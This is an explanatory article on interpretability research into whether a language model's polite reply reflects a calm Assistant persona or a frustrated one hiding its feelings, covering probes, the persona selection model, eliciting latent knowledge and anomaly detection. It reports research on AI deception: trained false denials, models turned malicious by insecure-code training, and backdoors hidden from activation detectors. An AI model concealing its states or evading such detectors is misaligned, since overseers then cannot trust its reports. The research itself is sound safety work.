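# Telling apart internal model states that produce the same output

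## The same reply with two possible causes inside the model

A large language model can produce the same text through different internal processes. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that it is useless, and the chatbot replies that it is sorry its last suggestion failed and would be glad to try another way. The model may represent the Assistant, the character whose lines it writes, as calm and unbothered by the insult. Or it may represent the Assistant as frustrated but keeping that frustration out of its reply.

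Telling the two causes apart is a problem for interpretability, the field that studies what neural networks compute between input and output. "Emotion" here means only what a model represents about a character, much as a novelist can know that a butler is furious while giving him only polite lines. Telling the two cases apart does not require knowing whether anything in the machine feels fury.

### From predicting text to playing an Assistant

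A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. During pre-training, developers adjust the model's parameters until it is good at predicting the next token in a huge collection of books, articles, forum threads and computer code. The result is called a base model.

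Predicting such text well takes more than knowledge of grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a base model writing a story about Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this story, the model has to keep track of what Linda believes, what David wants, and that David doesn't tell her. So a base model already has practice modeling people whose behavior doesn't match their inner state.

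A base model becomes a rudimentary chatbot when someone formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and lets the model fill in the Assistant's lines. In post-training, developers then reinforce helpful and accurate replies and suppress bad ones. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a plain-language summary of the same work, describes the user as talking, even after this training, to a character in a story that the AI generates rather than to the AI itself. This is why the Assistant and the model need separate names. "The model represents the Assistant as frustrated" describes the character, just as "the novelist made the butler furious" describes the butler.

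A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers for the token, called activations. Researchers read activations with probes. To build a probe for anger, they record the activations on many passages in which a character is angry and many in which nobody is, then fit a simple classifier that separates the two sets and can be applied to new passages. A working probe shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the model uses it to choose its words. To test whether it does, researchers steer the model by adding the anger direction to its activations, or subtracting it, as the model writes, and see whether the reply changes. Research in the Transformer Circuits Thread has found that representations of emotion concepts influence what Anthropic's model Claude writes, though this does not imply that Claude feels anything.

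### The persona selection model and emotionless assistants

According to the persona selection model, a theory of post-training that Marks and colleagues published at Anthropic in February 2026, a language model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, in pre-training, and post-training selects and refines one of them. This selection resembles updating on evidence. Each training example pairs a user's message with a reply, and it adds weight to hypotheses about the Assistant that would have predicted that reply and takes weight from those that would have predicted something else. A developer who rewards a reply therefore also teaches the model what sort of character gives such replies, even unintentionally.

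The best-known support for this is a result that initially puzzled people. Researchers trained models to slip insecure code into their answers to simple programming tasks, and the models went on to express a wish to harm humans, even though nothing in the code mentioned harm. According to the theory, someone who plants security holes for no reason is more likely than most people to be malicious, and the models learned this about the Assistant. The theory also explains why changing the prompts so that the user asks for insecure code prevents the problem. Supplying the code is then just following instructions and doesn't imply malice.

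There is also evidence from inside models. Claude Opus 4.5 has an internal feature that Marks and colleagues describe as "holding back one's true thoughts". A feature here is one of the many directions into which a sparse autoencoder, a trained tool, decomposes a model's activations. This one becomes active when Claude fails to reveal something it has information about, and also on stories about characters who conceal their thoughts or feelings. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes for emotion work as well on base models as on their post-trained versions, which suggests that post-training inherits emotional concepts rather than creating them. If so, a model can already represent a person who is upset and hides it before anyone trains it to be the Assistant.

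At least two characters would give the warm reply, one who isn't bothered by insults and one who is hurt but stays polite because the job demands it. Training on the reply strengthens both. Because they are about equally likely to give it, the reply alone doesn't determine which of them the Assistant becomes. That depends on how plausible each was beforehand and on whatever else the training data imply. Human writing contains many people who are hurt by insults, so Marks and colleagues think that a model trained on eager replies to aggressive users might infer that the Assistant is frustrated and lying about it.

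They compare four ways in which a developer could handle emotional expression:

1. Train the assistant to state that it has no emotions and to show as little as possible. Someone who is warm and personable in every other respect but denies having feelings looks like someone with something to hide. Marks and colleagues expect the model to think so too, and to conclude that the Assistant is inauthentic or dishonest.
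2. Train for the display that users like best, for example constant eagerness with never a sign of annoyance. The model may take the eagerness for a cover. It might then treat the Assistant as more deceptive in general, though they hope the effect would stop at white lies.
3. Intervene as little as possible. Marks and colleagues name no particular downside here, but they caution that leaving the emotions alone would not make them authentic. The displays would probably imitate what is common in the pre-training text, especially the output of earlier chatbots.
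4. Train a canned answer, to the effect that the status of AI emotions is unclear and that developers trained the assistant to say this. Hardly anyone in the pre-training text talks this way, so the side effects are hard to foresee. A more natural version would first teach the model that developers train assistants to answer like this, so that it has some grasp of where the behaviour comes from.

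Marks and colleagues do not decide between the two causes. They extend the reasoning to assistants that developers train not to claim moral status. The model might infer that such an Assistant believes it deserves moral status, has to deny this under pressure, and resents the developer for that.

Developers often give a chatbot a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes the conversation, and may want its contents kept secret. When a user asks about it, the assistant could answer "I do not have a system prompt", or it could say that it cannot disclose the contents. Both answers keep the secret, but only the first is false. The theory predicts that training on the first makes the Assistant more willing to lie, so its proponents recommend the second. The emotional case involves a similar but less clear-cut choice. An Assistant that says it is delighted after an insult makes a claim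 about its mood, while one that ignores the insult and continues with the task does not.

### What hangs on the difference

If the model represents the Assistant as someone who hides feelings, this may affect its behavior in conversations that have nothing to do with insults. A character who conceals frustration might also conceal a mistake in a calculation or a doubt about an instruction. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) gives the example of an employee who has been systematically trained to deny having opinions about the work. If you learned of this training, you would conclude that somebody had tampered with the employee's self-reports, rather than that the employee had no opinions, and you would trust all of those reports less.

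That inference goes further than the evidence supports. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) considers the same kind of trained denial and draws a narrower conclusion. It treats the denial as a response to a class of questions, one that extends exactly as far as the training that produced it. Such a denial would be poor evidence about the model's states, but it would not affect the model's answers about arithmetic or its own code. The two views differ on an empirical question, how far the effects of narrow training spread.

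The distinction also matters in practice, because someone who wants to know which Assistant is behind the warm reply cannot find out by reading it. Asking "are you upset?" does not help much, since post-training has shaped that answer too. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers inserted a pain state directly into the activations of Qwen, an open model, and asked the model what it noticed. They also tried an add-on trained to stop the model from denying feelings. With the add-on, under one wording of the question, Qwen reported a pattern with no emotional character in 90% to 96% of trials, including sham trials. It never named pain. A probe on the same activations told pain from sadness 98% to 99% of the time. In this experiment, Qwen's answers did not reveal what its activations held, though an artificially inserted state may behave differently from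 one that arises in conversation.

Longer behavioural testing helps somewhat. An Assistant that is concealing something might reveal it elsewhere, in a sulky refusal or in careless work for a rude user. But the tester then has to interpret the odd behaviour, which is difficult. When Anthropic assembled a large collection of examples of deception by language models, the last step was to have another model, GPT-5, review the candidates with the full facts of each case. About 25% of the labels changed, which suggests that deception is hard to tell from confusion.

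### Does training for calm produce concealment?

Marks and colleagues' claim about emotionless assistants is a prediction. A direct test would train one copy of a model to deny or mask emotion and another to express it, then look inside both for a frustrated Assistant. The closest experiment so far appears to be in *Gemma Needs Help*, where Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) tried to stop a model from showing distress.

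Soligo and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 3 27B tasks, many of them number puzzles with no solution, and repeatedly told it that its answer was wrong. Another model scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10. By the eighth turn, more than 70% of Gemma's conversations had reached 5 or higher, with apologies, capital letters and announcements that it was breaking down. Models from outside Google stayed below 1%. The researchers then reduced Gemma's frustration with direct preference optimisation, a form of training that shows a model pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely. After training on 280 pairs, each with a frustrated reply and a calm one to the same puzzle, the share of highly frustrated replies across all the tests fell from 35% to 0.3%.

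This kind of training for calm might teach a model to conceal emotion, and Soligo and colleagues checked whether it had. They measured emotion in the middle layers and found much less of it after training, even when both versions of the model processed the same highly frustrated text. They also varied which layers the training could change. If the model had only learned to filter its output, changing the late layers should have been enough. But training only layers 40 onward (of 62) had little effect, while training only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as training every layer. The training therefore seems to have reduced emotion inside Gemma to some extent, not just in its output.

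It is less clear how much this counts against the prediction. Soligo and colleagues doubt that Gemma could mask its states strategically, though they warn that "hidden emotions" may become a real problem in more capable models. Their training never asked Gemma to deny having feelings. They obtained the calm replies by telling Gemma that it was naturally calm and centred, then removed those reassurances before training. This matters on the persona account because the replies came from a character described as calm and may have carried traces of that description. The frustrated character also did not vanish. When the trained model had to continue a reply already deep in despair, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more.

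Readers of the forum post on *Gemma Needs Help* argued about the human parallel. One pointed to research in which training people to suppress negative thoughts generally left them better off, contrary to the common belief that bottled-up feelings fester. Under the persona selection model, the common belief may matter more than the research, because the theory depends on what a reader of human writing would expect of a person who never shows annoyance, and in novels that person's hidden feelings tend to fester.

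Two other experiments test whether such lessons spread. Africa and Pfau (2026), in *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are*, had a model guess the gender of bloggers from their writing, then trained it on either its correct conclusions or its wrong ones. The two versions evaded and deflected equally on unrelated questions about censorship in China. A harsher variant used only 34 persuasive wrong answers, for which a probe could recover the blogger's true gender from the activations 74% of the time. Training on these made the model somewhat more inclined to the Chinese government's framing but had no effect on a standard test of lying under pressure. These results count against the idea that training on any gap between what a model has worked out and what it says will make it a liar. A defender of the persona account can answer that a wrong guess about a stranger suggests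 a careless character more than a deceitful one.

The result in *Consciousness Cluster* goes the other way. After training on 600 examples in which the assistant claimed to be conscious and to have emotions, all three models in the study shifted in preferences that the examples were not meant to teach. Training an assistant to make claims about its inner life can evidently change its other preferences too. Nobody has shown that training it to deny an inner life has similar effects, which is what matters for the warm reply.

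### The case that nothing is hidden

A sceptic could argue that a courteous reply to an insult may involve neither calm nor concealed anger. Thousands of training examples pair abuse with courtesy, and a model could learn the pairing as a reflex, without representing how the Assistant feels about the insult. On this view, readers imagine the concealed anger because they would have felt it themselves.

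*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) supports a general version of this doubt. It argues that standard fine-tuning shapes what a model does, not what it believes, so a model trained to state falsehoods may be following a hardcoded habit rather than a deceptive strategy. Marks and colleagues themselves describe a similar possibility, in which a model denies knowledge by switching to a character who lacks it, so no character is lying.

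The evidence so far is mixed on whether models are lying when they deny being sentient. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026), several open models said that they were not sentient, and classifiers built by other researchers to distinguish truth from falsehood using activations gave no sign that the models were lying. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that suppressing features related to deception and role-play made a Llama model report experience more often. The same suppression made its answers more truthful in 28 of 29 categories of factual question, so the features do seem related to honesty. Both studies ask about sentience, and a claim about sentience is much harder to judge right or wrong than one about a character's mood. Their results also depend on how well their methods detect lies.

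The sceptic's position adds a third possibility to the original two. When the model writes the warm reply, it may represent the Assistant as calm, represent it as frustrated but hiding it, or not represent the Assistant's mood at all. If a probe finds no frustration, that result alone cannot distinguish a calm Assistant from one whose mood is not represented. If a probe does find frustration, researchers still have to show that it is the Assistant's, because the probe could be detecting the frustration of the user who wrote the insult.

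## What can differ inside a model when its words do not

How much can differ inside a model depends on the sense in which two replies are identical. They may contain the same words. The model may also have given the same probability to every word it could have written instead, or the replies may come from two models that behave alike on every possible input.

### Same words, same probabilities, same behaviour

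Using the same words is the loosest way two outputs can match. Software draws each token according to the model's probabilities, so the same words can have different probabilities in different conversations. For example, the opening word "Sorry" might have a probability of 95% in one conversation and 60% in another, where a curt "Fine" has 35%. If "Sorry" is drawn both times, the transcripts can look the same despite this difference. Matching words are therefore compatible with almost any internal difference, including some that a tester could detect by generating the reply again a few hundred times.

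A stricter match requires the same probability for every possible next token. Sampling that token again then cannot distinguish the two states. The two conversations can still diverge later, for instance when the user asks a question whose answer depends on something the model has computed but not yet used.

The strictest match is between two models that give the same output probabilities for every possible input. No behavioural test can tell them apart, and they can differ only in how they compute those probabilities. Some of these differences are trivial. For example, reordering the neurons in a layer and moving their connections with them leaves every output the same. In a more interesting case, one model would work out the Assistant's mood while computing its reply, and the other would compute the same probabilities without doing so.

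Most real comparisons fall in between. Two models agree on a test set, or two conversations have roughly the same probabilities.

### Where a difference can sit

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model's activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Only the sampling of the next token is random. Running the same weights on the same transcript again therefore gives the same activations, apart from rounding differences between machines.

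A given model reading a given transcript has only one possible internal state behind its warm reply, and the problem is to say what that state represents. To compare a calm case with a frustrated one, researchers have to change the earlier text or the weights. They can add a system prompt in which the Assistant is sick of rude customers but must stay polite, or train a second version of the model. Steering is an exception because it edits the activations directly, but it may produce states that no text would.

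The final layer narrows the possibilities further. There, the model multiplies the current token's activation vector h by a matrix W, which has one row per vocabulary token, to give each token a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities determine only the differences between scores.

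In a toy model, h might consist of two numbers, a and b, and the vocabulary might have three tokens with scores a, b and a + b. The logarithm of the ratio of the third probability to the second is then a, and that of the third to the first is b. The three probabilities therefore determine both numbers, so no two different vectors give the same probabilities. If the vocabulary had only the first two tokens, the probabilities would determine only a − b, and the vectors (1, 0) and (3, 2) would give the same probabilities.

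Real models have far more tokens than they need for this. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a final vector of 4,096 numbers. Two final vectors h and h′ give equal probabilities only if W(h − h′) has the same value in all 128,000 places. Unless W has an unusual structure, that happens only when h and h′ are equal. At worst, one direction is left over that raises every score by the same amount. (Just before this step the model also rescales the vector, which removes nearly all information about its overall length.)

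If a calm and a frustrated Assistant lead to exactly the same next-token probabilities, their final vectors are practically the same too, so the difference must be elsewhere. It may be in earlier layers at the same token, where the model computes something that it does not pass on. Or it may be at earlier tokens, in activations that will be used at later ones. Transformers move information between tokens through a mechanism called attention, which works at every layer. A model could compute the Assistant's mood while processing the insult but not use it to write "Sorry". Three turns later, when the user asks whether the Assistant is upset, attention could retrieve it.

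A probe on the final vector finds nothing that the full list of probabilities doesn't already contain, which is a reason to look for hidden emotions in the middle layers. But the full list is rarely available, since commercial services tend to return the probabilities of a few top tokens at most. The argument also weakens when the probabilities are only approximately equal, because W may barely respond to some directions, so two quite different vectors can give nearly the same list.

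### Some difference nearly always exists

Two different conversations with the same model very rarely produce exactly the same internal state. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that standard transformer language models are almost surely injective, meaning that different texts produce different final vectors at the last token. The proof assumes random initial weights, smooth activation functions and a finite number of training steps.

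The proof treats the squared distance between the final vectors of two different texts as a function of the model's weights. Every component of the model is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so this function is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so small that randomly drawn weights have no chance of landing in it. This function isn't zero everywhere, because weights can be chosen to separate the two texts, for example by making the last token attend to the first place where they differ. Training doesn't move the weights into that set either, because a training step can stretch and bend the space of possible weights but can't flatten a region with volume into one with no volume.

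A designer can still create exceptions, for instance by giving two tokens the same initial vector. To see whether any arise in practice, Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of every pair among 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion comparisons, and found no two alike. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the 10 prompts with the closest states. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, again without a match. Storing the weights at lower precision did not produce matches either.

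*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that transformers are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, because some of their steps map different inputs to the same output. The result holds only because the inputs are restricted to actual text rather than arbitrary vectors.

Finding a difference in the activations behind a warm reply therefore proves very little. Suppose a researcher gives one Assistant a system prompt that describes it as serene and another a prompt that describes it as fed up. She collects polite replies from both and finds a classifier that tells their activations apart. The theorem guarantees that the activations would differ, even if the only difference between the prompts were a comma. Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the activations at a single layer, and it made no errors on 100 prompts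 of 20 tokens each. The activations therefore still contain the words "fed up", along with anything the model has inferred from them, and the classifier may be detecting only those words. A probing study needs controls to rule that out.

Injectivity also means that if a probe finds no trace of the difference between the two prompts, the information is still there, perhaps in a form the probe can't read. Injectivity doesn't establish whether the model itself can use that information.

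### Two reporters that agree on all the training data

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, described a related problem several years earlier in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after a given series of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture looks normal. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor must have inferred that the thief will tamper with the camera. The problem is how to get this information out of the predictor.

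One approach is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state, using simple scenarios that people can judge with confidence. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. The direct translator puts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person who watched the video would believe and gives that as its answer. If the human labels are correct, both reporters give the same answers on all the training data, so the data don't favour either. If people sometimes make mistakes, the data favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them. The two reporters disagree only in the cases that matter, when the camera would fool a person.

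A probe's output can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose researchers train an anger probe on passages in which angry characters shout and slam doors. The probe may learn to detect the anger the model attributes to a character or the anger a reader would see in the text. These match in the training passages but differ when a character is furious but polite.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outside proposals for how to make training favor the direct translator. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, on the assumption that a human simulator would use little of that state. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter can use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a human would consider compatible with the video. Its answers then vary a great deal without revealing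 what the predictor has inferred.

### Asking whether a reply has its usual cause

By 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had shifted almost entirely to a different approach, which Christiano set out in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The approach is to check whether an output came about for the normal reason, rather than to translate the model's internal state. Normally, the diamond appears on camera because light bounces off a stable object, and a good explanation of the model would capture how it gets from that fact to its forecast. If a robber swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames, the model forecasts the same picture, but the explanation no longer accounts for it.

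Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing inside a model, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. Unusual processing can occur on an unremarkable input. Christiano suggests testing the method on language models that can produce one behaviour through two mechanisms, and some of his examples resemble the warm reply. In one, a character in a story screams, and the model represents the character as either scared or excited. In another, a character answers a factual question incorrectly, either because the model lacks the correct answer or because it represents the character as someone who doesn't know it or would lie.

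The method needs a set of trusted cases, which may include some bad ones. Christiano therefore assumes that bad reasons account for at most a small share, ε, of the behaviour in the trusted set. He then considers every collection of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of that behaviour. If any such collection fails to explain a new case, the method flags the case. This caution produces false alarms. If a billion equally common good reasons lie behind the behaviour and ε is one in a billion, each good reason looks as suspicious as tampering. New solutions are a more serious problem, because a clever defence against a robber is as abnormal as a hacked camera if nobody tried to rob the vault during training.

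For the warm reply, the trusted cases would be polite replies from an Assistant that the model represents as calm. Collecting them seems to require a way to tell whether the model represents the Assistant as calm or frustrated, which is the original problem. If post-training has produced an Assistant that is frustrated whenever it is polite to a rude user, frustration is the normal reason for its politeness, and an anomaly detector would not flag it.

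### Where the two programmes stand

Much of the experimental work uses models deliberately trained to have a second mechanism. EleutherAI trained "quirky" language models that answer as accurately as possible when a prompt begins with "Alice:" and follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it begins with "Bob:". The rule is sometimes right, so the same answer can come from either mechanism. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), Johnston and colleagues tested a range of detectors on such models. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

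The newest method tests a model's weights instead of its activations, because other researchers have shown that an attacker can make harmful processing look normal in the activations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how much each change disturbs the model's output on different inputs. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, their disturbances should rise and fall together from one change to the next. An input whose disturbances don't match those of any trusted input is suspect.

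Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the method on backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. On image models, across seven kinds of attack and four datasets, it scored 0.93 on a standard rating of defences, against 0.83 for the next best. On language models it ranked a triggered input above a clean one at least 98% of the time, even when the model had been trained to hide the trigger from activation-based detectors. These are strong scores, but a planted backdoor is a mechanism separate from the model's normal operation, whereas a model's representation of a polite but irritated person probably shares most of its mechanisms with its representation of a polite and contented one. The researchers call backdoors a stand-in, chosen because nobody can reliably produce natural examples of deceptive reasoning.

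ARC has concentrated on the more basic problem of what an explanation of a neural network is and how to find one. As a test, it asks whether an analysis of the weights can predict a network's average output with less computation than running the network on many samples. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) succeeded for simple networks with random weights. Their method starts from statistics of the inputs, such as means and variances, and calculates how each layer changes them. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling across a wide range of amounts of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. These networks are untrained, so they contain nothing that resembles a belief or a mood.

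In 2026 Christiano came back to lead ARC and described its prospects in *Returning to ARC*. ARC's plan depends on two assumptions. He thinks it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, but he puts the chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He still thinks explanations could help developers train models according to the causes of their behaviour, which was the original idea, but ARC has done little on this recently because the bottleneck is finding explanations at all. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress within a year, towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

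### Whether a mechanism has only one correct description

Both programmes assume that there is a fact about which mechanism produced an output. The activations behind a warm reply are a definite set of numbers, but more than one description of what they compute may be correct.

An early example comes from modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 8 + 6 = 2. Earlier work had found that small transformers trained on this task place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks often use the midpoint between the two numbers instead. This works because all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. When the researchers varied the networks' width and attention strength, the networks switched abruptly between the two algorithms. Both give correct answers, though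 the midpoint method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum. Networks compensate by using several circles at once.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that both kinds of network, which give the same answers but appear to work differently inside, carry out the same procedure at a more abstract level. That procedure is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers. So whether two networks do the same thing depends on how much detail the description includes.

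Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that several descriptions can fit a single network, even at a fixed level of detail. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every candidate explanation of certain kinds.

They did this in two directions. First they listed every circuit, meaning every part of the network that could run on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they counted the ways to read its neurons as logic gates consistently with their activations, and found 535.8 on average, or 45,543 in total. In the other direction, they started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like either algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested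 each group by changing its neurons and the corresponding step in the same way and checking whether the outputs still agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first method, and fewer than 2% did under the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

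Méloux and colleagues studied only toy networks, so they acknowledge that language models may be different, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show that it does. They also raise the possibility that an explanation doesn't need to be the only one if it predicts what the model does and lets people control it.

That answer works better for some claims about the warm reply than for others. "The model computes frustration, then suppresses it before writing" describes an algorithm with ordered steps, and Méloux and colleagues found many rivals to claims of this kind. "The activations carry information about the Assistant's frustration, and changing them changes the reply" is a much weaker claim. Researchers can test it without knowing the whole algorithm, and it may be enough to tell a calm Assistant from a frustrated one.

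### Super-Spartans and lookup tables

Behaviourist philosophers such as Gilbert Ryle held that being angry is, roughly, being disposed to act angrily under the right circumstances. Hilary Putnam objected in "Brains and Behavior" (1963) by imagining super-Spartans, who feel pain but have trained themselves never to wince or cry out. They still admit to being in pain, so he then imagined people who don't even admit it. If such people are conceivable, pain cannot simply be a disposition to behave as if in pain. An assistant trained to stay cheerful under abuse and deny any annoyance is in a similar position, though the issue here is what the model represents, not what anyone feels.

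Ned Block made a related argument about intelligence in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length and looks up its next line. It would converse as well as a person, yet Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. The same applies to moods, because such a machine could store the warm reply and every follow-up to it, but no part of it would represent the Assistant as calm or frustrated.

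Someone who thinks that only dispositions matter can accept much of this. The super-Spartans would presumably show their pain if they lost their reasons for hiding it, which is also a disposition, and nobody could build Block's table, because it would not fit into the universe. If two Assistants give the same warm reply today but are disposed to act differently next week, both sides agree that they differ. The dispute is only about models that behave alike on every possible input. Nobody can test every input, so even a strict behaviourist has a reason to look at the activations, as evidence of what a model would do in untested conversations. Those who side with Block and think that inner organisation is what counts have to say which of the many descriptions that fit a network matters.

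## How paired probing studies are built and what can mislead them

A probing study of the Assistant's hidden mood compares transcripts with similar replies, where the context suggests that the Assistant is calm in some and frustrated in others. Some probe will nearly always separate the two sets, so most of the work is choosing transcripts that differ in mood and as little else as possible.

### Two kinds of probe

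The simplest probe is a difference of means. If h is the activation vector at one layer and token, researchers average h over the angry cases, average it over the other cases, and subtract:

w = mean(h | angry) − mean(h | not angry)

The score for a new passage is w · h, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. A high score means that the activations lie far along the direction from the other cases to the angry ones.

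Logistic regression gives a probability instead:

P(angry | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An algorithm adjusts w and the number b until the probabilities fit the training labels as well as possible, usually with a penalty that keeps w small.

The two methods can give different directions. Suppose h has only two numbers, the first equal to anger plus formality and the second equal to formality alone. Suppose also that both sets of passages are equally formal on average. The difference of means then uses only the first number, so formality adds noise to every score. Logistic regression learns to subtract the second number from the first, which removes the noise. But it can just as easily exploit a regularity that the researchers overlooked, such as a punctuation habit found only in the angry set.

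Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used a version of the difference of means to build vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories per emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions, which removes what the stories have in common. They then recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the main directions in which these varied, and removed those directions from the vectors.

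### Tokens and layers

Researchers also have to choose where to read the activations. For the stories, Sofroniew and colleagues used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and averaged over all tokens from the 50th onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. In conversations they often used the colon after the word "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The reply's wording can't influence the score at that point, although the model may already be preparing it. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) instead used the last token of the finished response, by which time the model has settled on an honest or a deceptive answer.

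Early layers mostly reflect the current word, and later ones reflect more of the context. Many studies test every layer and report the best one, which can be misleading because that layer may have scored highest by chance. When Kumar resampled the data for a 62-layer Gemma 3 model, the 95% range for the best layer ran from 9 to 61. In a fair test, researchers choose the layer using one set of transcripts and report its score on another.

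### Ways to pair the cases

One design changes the opening of a text and keeps the rest the same. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote two versions of a message in which a user says that married life has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes plans for a big anniversary party in identical words. If the probe's score differs on the words about the party, the difference must come from the opening.

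*Telling FIBS* (2026) applies the same idea to a one-word reply. In one of its pairs, Qwen3.5 answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint. In the honest case, the hint points to the correct answer, C. In the deceptive case, it points to D, and the model argues for D even though it chose C in all ten samples without a hint. The researchers then ask a follow-up question and fill in the reply "Yes." themselves, which is true in the first case and a lie in the second. They also score each transcript with "No." as the reply and subtract that score from the "Yes." score, which removes whatever the earlier conversation adds to both.

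A second design changes a single number. In another prompt from Sofroniew and colleagues, a user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The two messages match in topic, style and nearly every word, but only the second describes a dangerous overdose. Neither contains frightened vocabulary, so a fear probe that reacts to the change can't be responding to such words.

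Neither design separates the emotion a character feels from the one the character shows. To separate them, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which the speaker feels one emotion and displays another. They used 15 emotions and collected 100 dialogues for each of the 210 combinations of a felt emotion and a different displayed one. Each dialogue follows a short scenario. In one, Cameron has lost a promotion to a less experienced colleague and is privately desperate, with medical bills to pay, but stays calm when a coworker asks about it. The instructions for generating the dialogues required the speaker's words to give no hint of the real emotion. The researchers then computed one set of probes by grouping the dialogues by felt emotion and another by grouping them by displayed emotion.

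Felt and displayed emotions always differ in this dataset, so every angry character is hiding their anger. A probe for felt anger built from this data may therefore detect concealment as much as anger, which is roughly how Sofroniew and colleagues came to interpret theirs. To separate the two, researchers need dialogues in which angry characters show their anger.

A fourth design varies the emotions of two speakers. Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write conversations between a human and an AI assistant, with a randomly chosen emotion for each, such as an excited human and a melancholy assistant. From these conversations they built four types of probe, covering each speaker's emotion on the human's turns and on the assistant's turns. They repeated the experiment with speakers called "Person 1" and "Person 2" to check whether anything was special about the Assistant. Random assignment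 keeps one speaker's emotion from predicting the other's, but only if the model that writes the dialogues follows its instructions equally well for every pair of emotions. For example, it may write a convincing apology to an angry person more easily than a gleeful reply.

Finally, researchers can run the same prompt through two models, such as a base model and its post-trained version. Sofroniew and colleagues applied the same vectors to both and compared the scores at the colon before the reply. This assumes that each direction represents the same concept in both models. If post-training only shifted the direction for anger slightly, the anger score would fall even though what the model represents had not changed. Researchers can check for this by fitting a new probe to each model.

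### An example with four cells

Suppose that researchers test an anger probe on all four combinations of felt and shown emotion and get these average scores, which are invented:

| | Shown angry | Shown calm |
|---|---|---|
| Felt angry | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Felt calm | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The effect of felt anger is the average of the top row minus the average of the bottom row, or 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.3. The effect of shown anger is the average of the left column minus the average of the right, or 0.85 − 0.35 = 0.5. So this probe mainly tracks shown anger. An actor who rants while feeling calm scores 0.8, while a furious clerk who stays polite scores 0.6, so no cut-off separates the characters who feel angry from those who don't.

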